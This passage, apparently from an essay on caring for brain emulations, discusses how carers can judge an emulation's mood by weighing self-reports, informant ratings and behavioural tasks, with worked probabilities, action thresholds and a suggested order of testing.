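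A little evidence suggests that tasks can track changes within one person. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which people pressed a key for some signals and held back for others. Changes in a person's performance predicted whether they would eat snacks in the next hour, but differences between people did not predict who snacked more. Abram, McInnes and colleagues (2026), in *Reward pursuit during a translational reward task correlates with anhedonia reductions*, found that depressed patients' behaviour on a reward task was related to how much their anhedonia eased after magnetic stimulation. But their behaviour might show who benefits from the treatment rather than how their mood is changing. The very weak correlations in the daily-life study of self-control are also a reason for caution.

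### Which evidence should lead

The best source of evidence depends on whether the emulation's language and insight are intact.

| Language | Insight | Leading evidence | It complains, but tasks are normal | It says it is fine, but tasks are poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Questionnaires and conversation | Believe the complaint | Look for a fault, or a reason to hide distress |
| Impaired | Intact | Pictures, sliders or a yes-no signal | Believe the complaint if the answers pass the checks | Ask again in another format, then look for a fault |
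| Intact | Impaired | Ratings by someone who knew the person, and changes in behaviour | Take the complaint seriously and look for its cause | Give the reassurance little weight |
| Impaired | Impaired | Changes in behaviour, and the response to better conditions | Treat its mood as unknown, but try to help | Treat its mood as unknown |

If language and insight are both intact, the emulation is much like an ordinary patient, and what it says should take priority over the task results. Olivier Corneille and Bertram Gawronski go further, arguing that self-reports are generally better than tests that try to measure attitudes and feelings indirectly (reported in Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Self-report measures outperform implicit tools in assessing thoughts and feelings*). If an emulation has reasons to lie, it is better to address them directly, for example by letting it talk to an independent advocate,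 than to use indirect tests to get around them.

If only language is impaired, the emulation's own judgement is still the best evidence, but it is hard to elicit. When its words and its picture answers disagree, carers should trust the format in which it passes the known-answer questions. If it fails them in both formats, carers should treat it for now like an emulation with both impairments.

Poor insight is harder to recognise, because self-reports of it may be wrong. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (2025) found that people who rated themselves as good at monitoring their own thinking tended to be worse at judging whether their answers to reasoning puzzles were correct. Carers should therefore rely on performance tests, such as the memory-prediction test described earlier.

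When an emulation has poor insight into its own mood, a relative's observations should usually count for more than the tasks. Research in schools gives this some support. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* (2022) compared a behavioural task with questionnaires completed by pupils and teachers. The teachers' questionnaire had the highest correlation with pupils' behaviour and school results, although researchers had expected it to be the worst measure. Teachers see pupils every day, so an engineer who had met the emulation only in test sessions might judge its mood less accurately.

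If an emulation has both impairments, its carers may have no trustworthy evidence of its mood. They could alternate between ordinary weeks and weeks with more music or company, and ask someone who does not know which is which to rate recordings of its behaviour. If it was more active and sought more contact in the weeks with extra music or company, the carers would have found something that helped, even if they could not tell how unhappy it had been.

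### Complaints, reassurance and false alarms

A coherent complaint should count as evidence of depression even when every task result is normal. A complaint is coherent if the emulation repeats it in different words, answers reversed questions consistently and can say what is wrong, for example that it no longer looks forward to its daughter's calls. Three normal task results lower the chance of depression only from 59% to 45%, which is still more than twice the starting figure. Normal results are weak evidence against depression because people with anhedonia often do well on these tasks.

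How much "I am fine" should reassure carers depends much more on the emulation's insight. With good insight, the statement lowers the chance of depression from 20% to 4%. If 80% of depressed emulations with poor insight would say they were fine, compared with 85% of contented ones, the likelihood ratio would be 0.94 and the chance would fall only to 19%. If carers thought good and poor insight were equally likely, the chance would fall to 12%.

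Complaints can be wrong too, because of poor insight or a motive to exaggerate. Whether carers should act anyway depends on what a false alarm would cost. They should act if the chance of depression is greater than

harm of acting needlessly / (harm of acting needlessly + benefit of acting when needed)

An extra visit does little harm. If its benefit to a depressed emulation is 19 times the harm of an unnecessary visit, carers should arrange one whenever the chance of depression is above 5%. Altering the emulation's simulated serotonin is riskier. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, carers should do it only when the chance of depression is above 50%. An emulation that complained of low mood but did well on three tasks, and so has a 45% chance of depression, should therefore get the visits but not the change to its brain.

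The number of false alarms also matters. Among 100 emulations, 20 of them depressed, the questionnaire would flag 17 of the depressed ones and 12 of the others. Finding 17 unhappy emulations would be well worth 12 unnecessary visits. But if carers also treated a low score on any one of the three tasks as an alarm, the tasks would flag 67 of the 80 contented emulations, assuming the halfway cut-offs and independent results. Carers would soon stop taking alarms seriously, so a single low task score, unlike a complaint, is not enough reason to act.

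Generous responses to complaints could also encourage more complaints. If visitors came only when the emulation said it was sad, it might learn to say so. Carers could avoid this by arranging regular visits regardless of what it said, and using complaints to decide what else it needed.

Outsiders often underestimate the well-being of people with locked-in syndrome, and carers who dismissed all of an emulation's cheerful answers would make the same mistake. They should believe the emulation when it says it is well, unless testing has given them a reason to doubt its insight or honesty.

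### An order of testing

Carers should start with quick, informative tests and use long tasks only when needed. After a high questionnaire score, a blunted reward bias would raise the chance of depression from 59% to 63%, and a normal one would lower it to 54%. Neither result would change what carers should do first, so they have no reason to put an unhappy emulation through 300 tedious trials of the reward task.

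One possible order is:

1. **Watch and listen.** If the emulation begs for help, seems terrified or keeps making the same coherent complaint, stop testing and help it.
2. **Check its answers.** Use the known-answer and reversed questions, with pictures if words fail.
3. **Ask about mood and interest.** Also ask whether anything hurts or frightens it. If reliable answers show clear distress, stop and help.
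4. **Test its insight.** If insight seems good, the emulation says it is well and it has no obvious reason to hide distress, testing can end for the day.
5. **Ask someone who knew the original person.** They should rate the emulation without knowing what it has said about its mood.
6. **Run the control tasks and the reward check.** Repair any fault they reveal before going on.
7. **Run the mood tasks over several days.** Compare the averages with the original person's baseline and with the emulation's own earlier scores.
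8. **Improve its conditions.** If its mood is still unclear, make one easily reversible change at a time and watch what happens.

To help, carers would end the session, ask the emulation what it wanted and look for an obvious cause, such as a fault that caused pain. They could give the full questionnaire later, when the emulation was calmer, to measure how bad its mood was and whether it improved.

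Step 4 could miss an unhappy emulation, since good insight into memory does not guarantee insight into mood. Carers should repeat the first four steps every few weeks of the emulation's own time. If an emulation seems well and is willing, they should also ask it to complete all the tasks early on, as a baseline in case its mood later seems to change.
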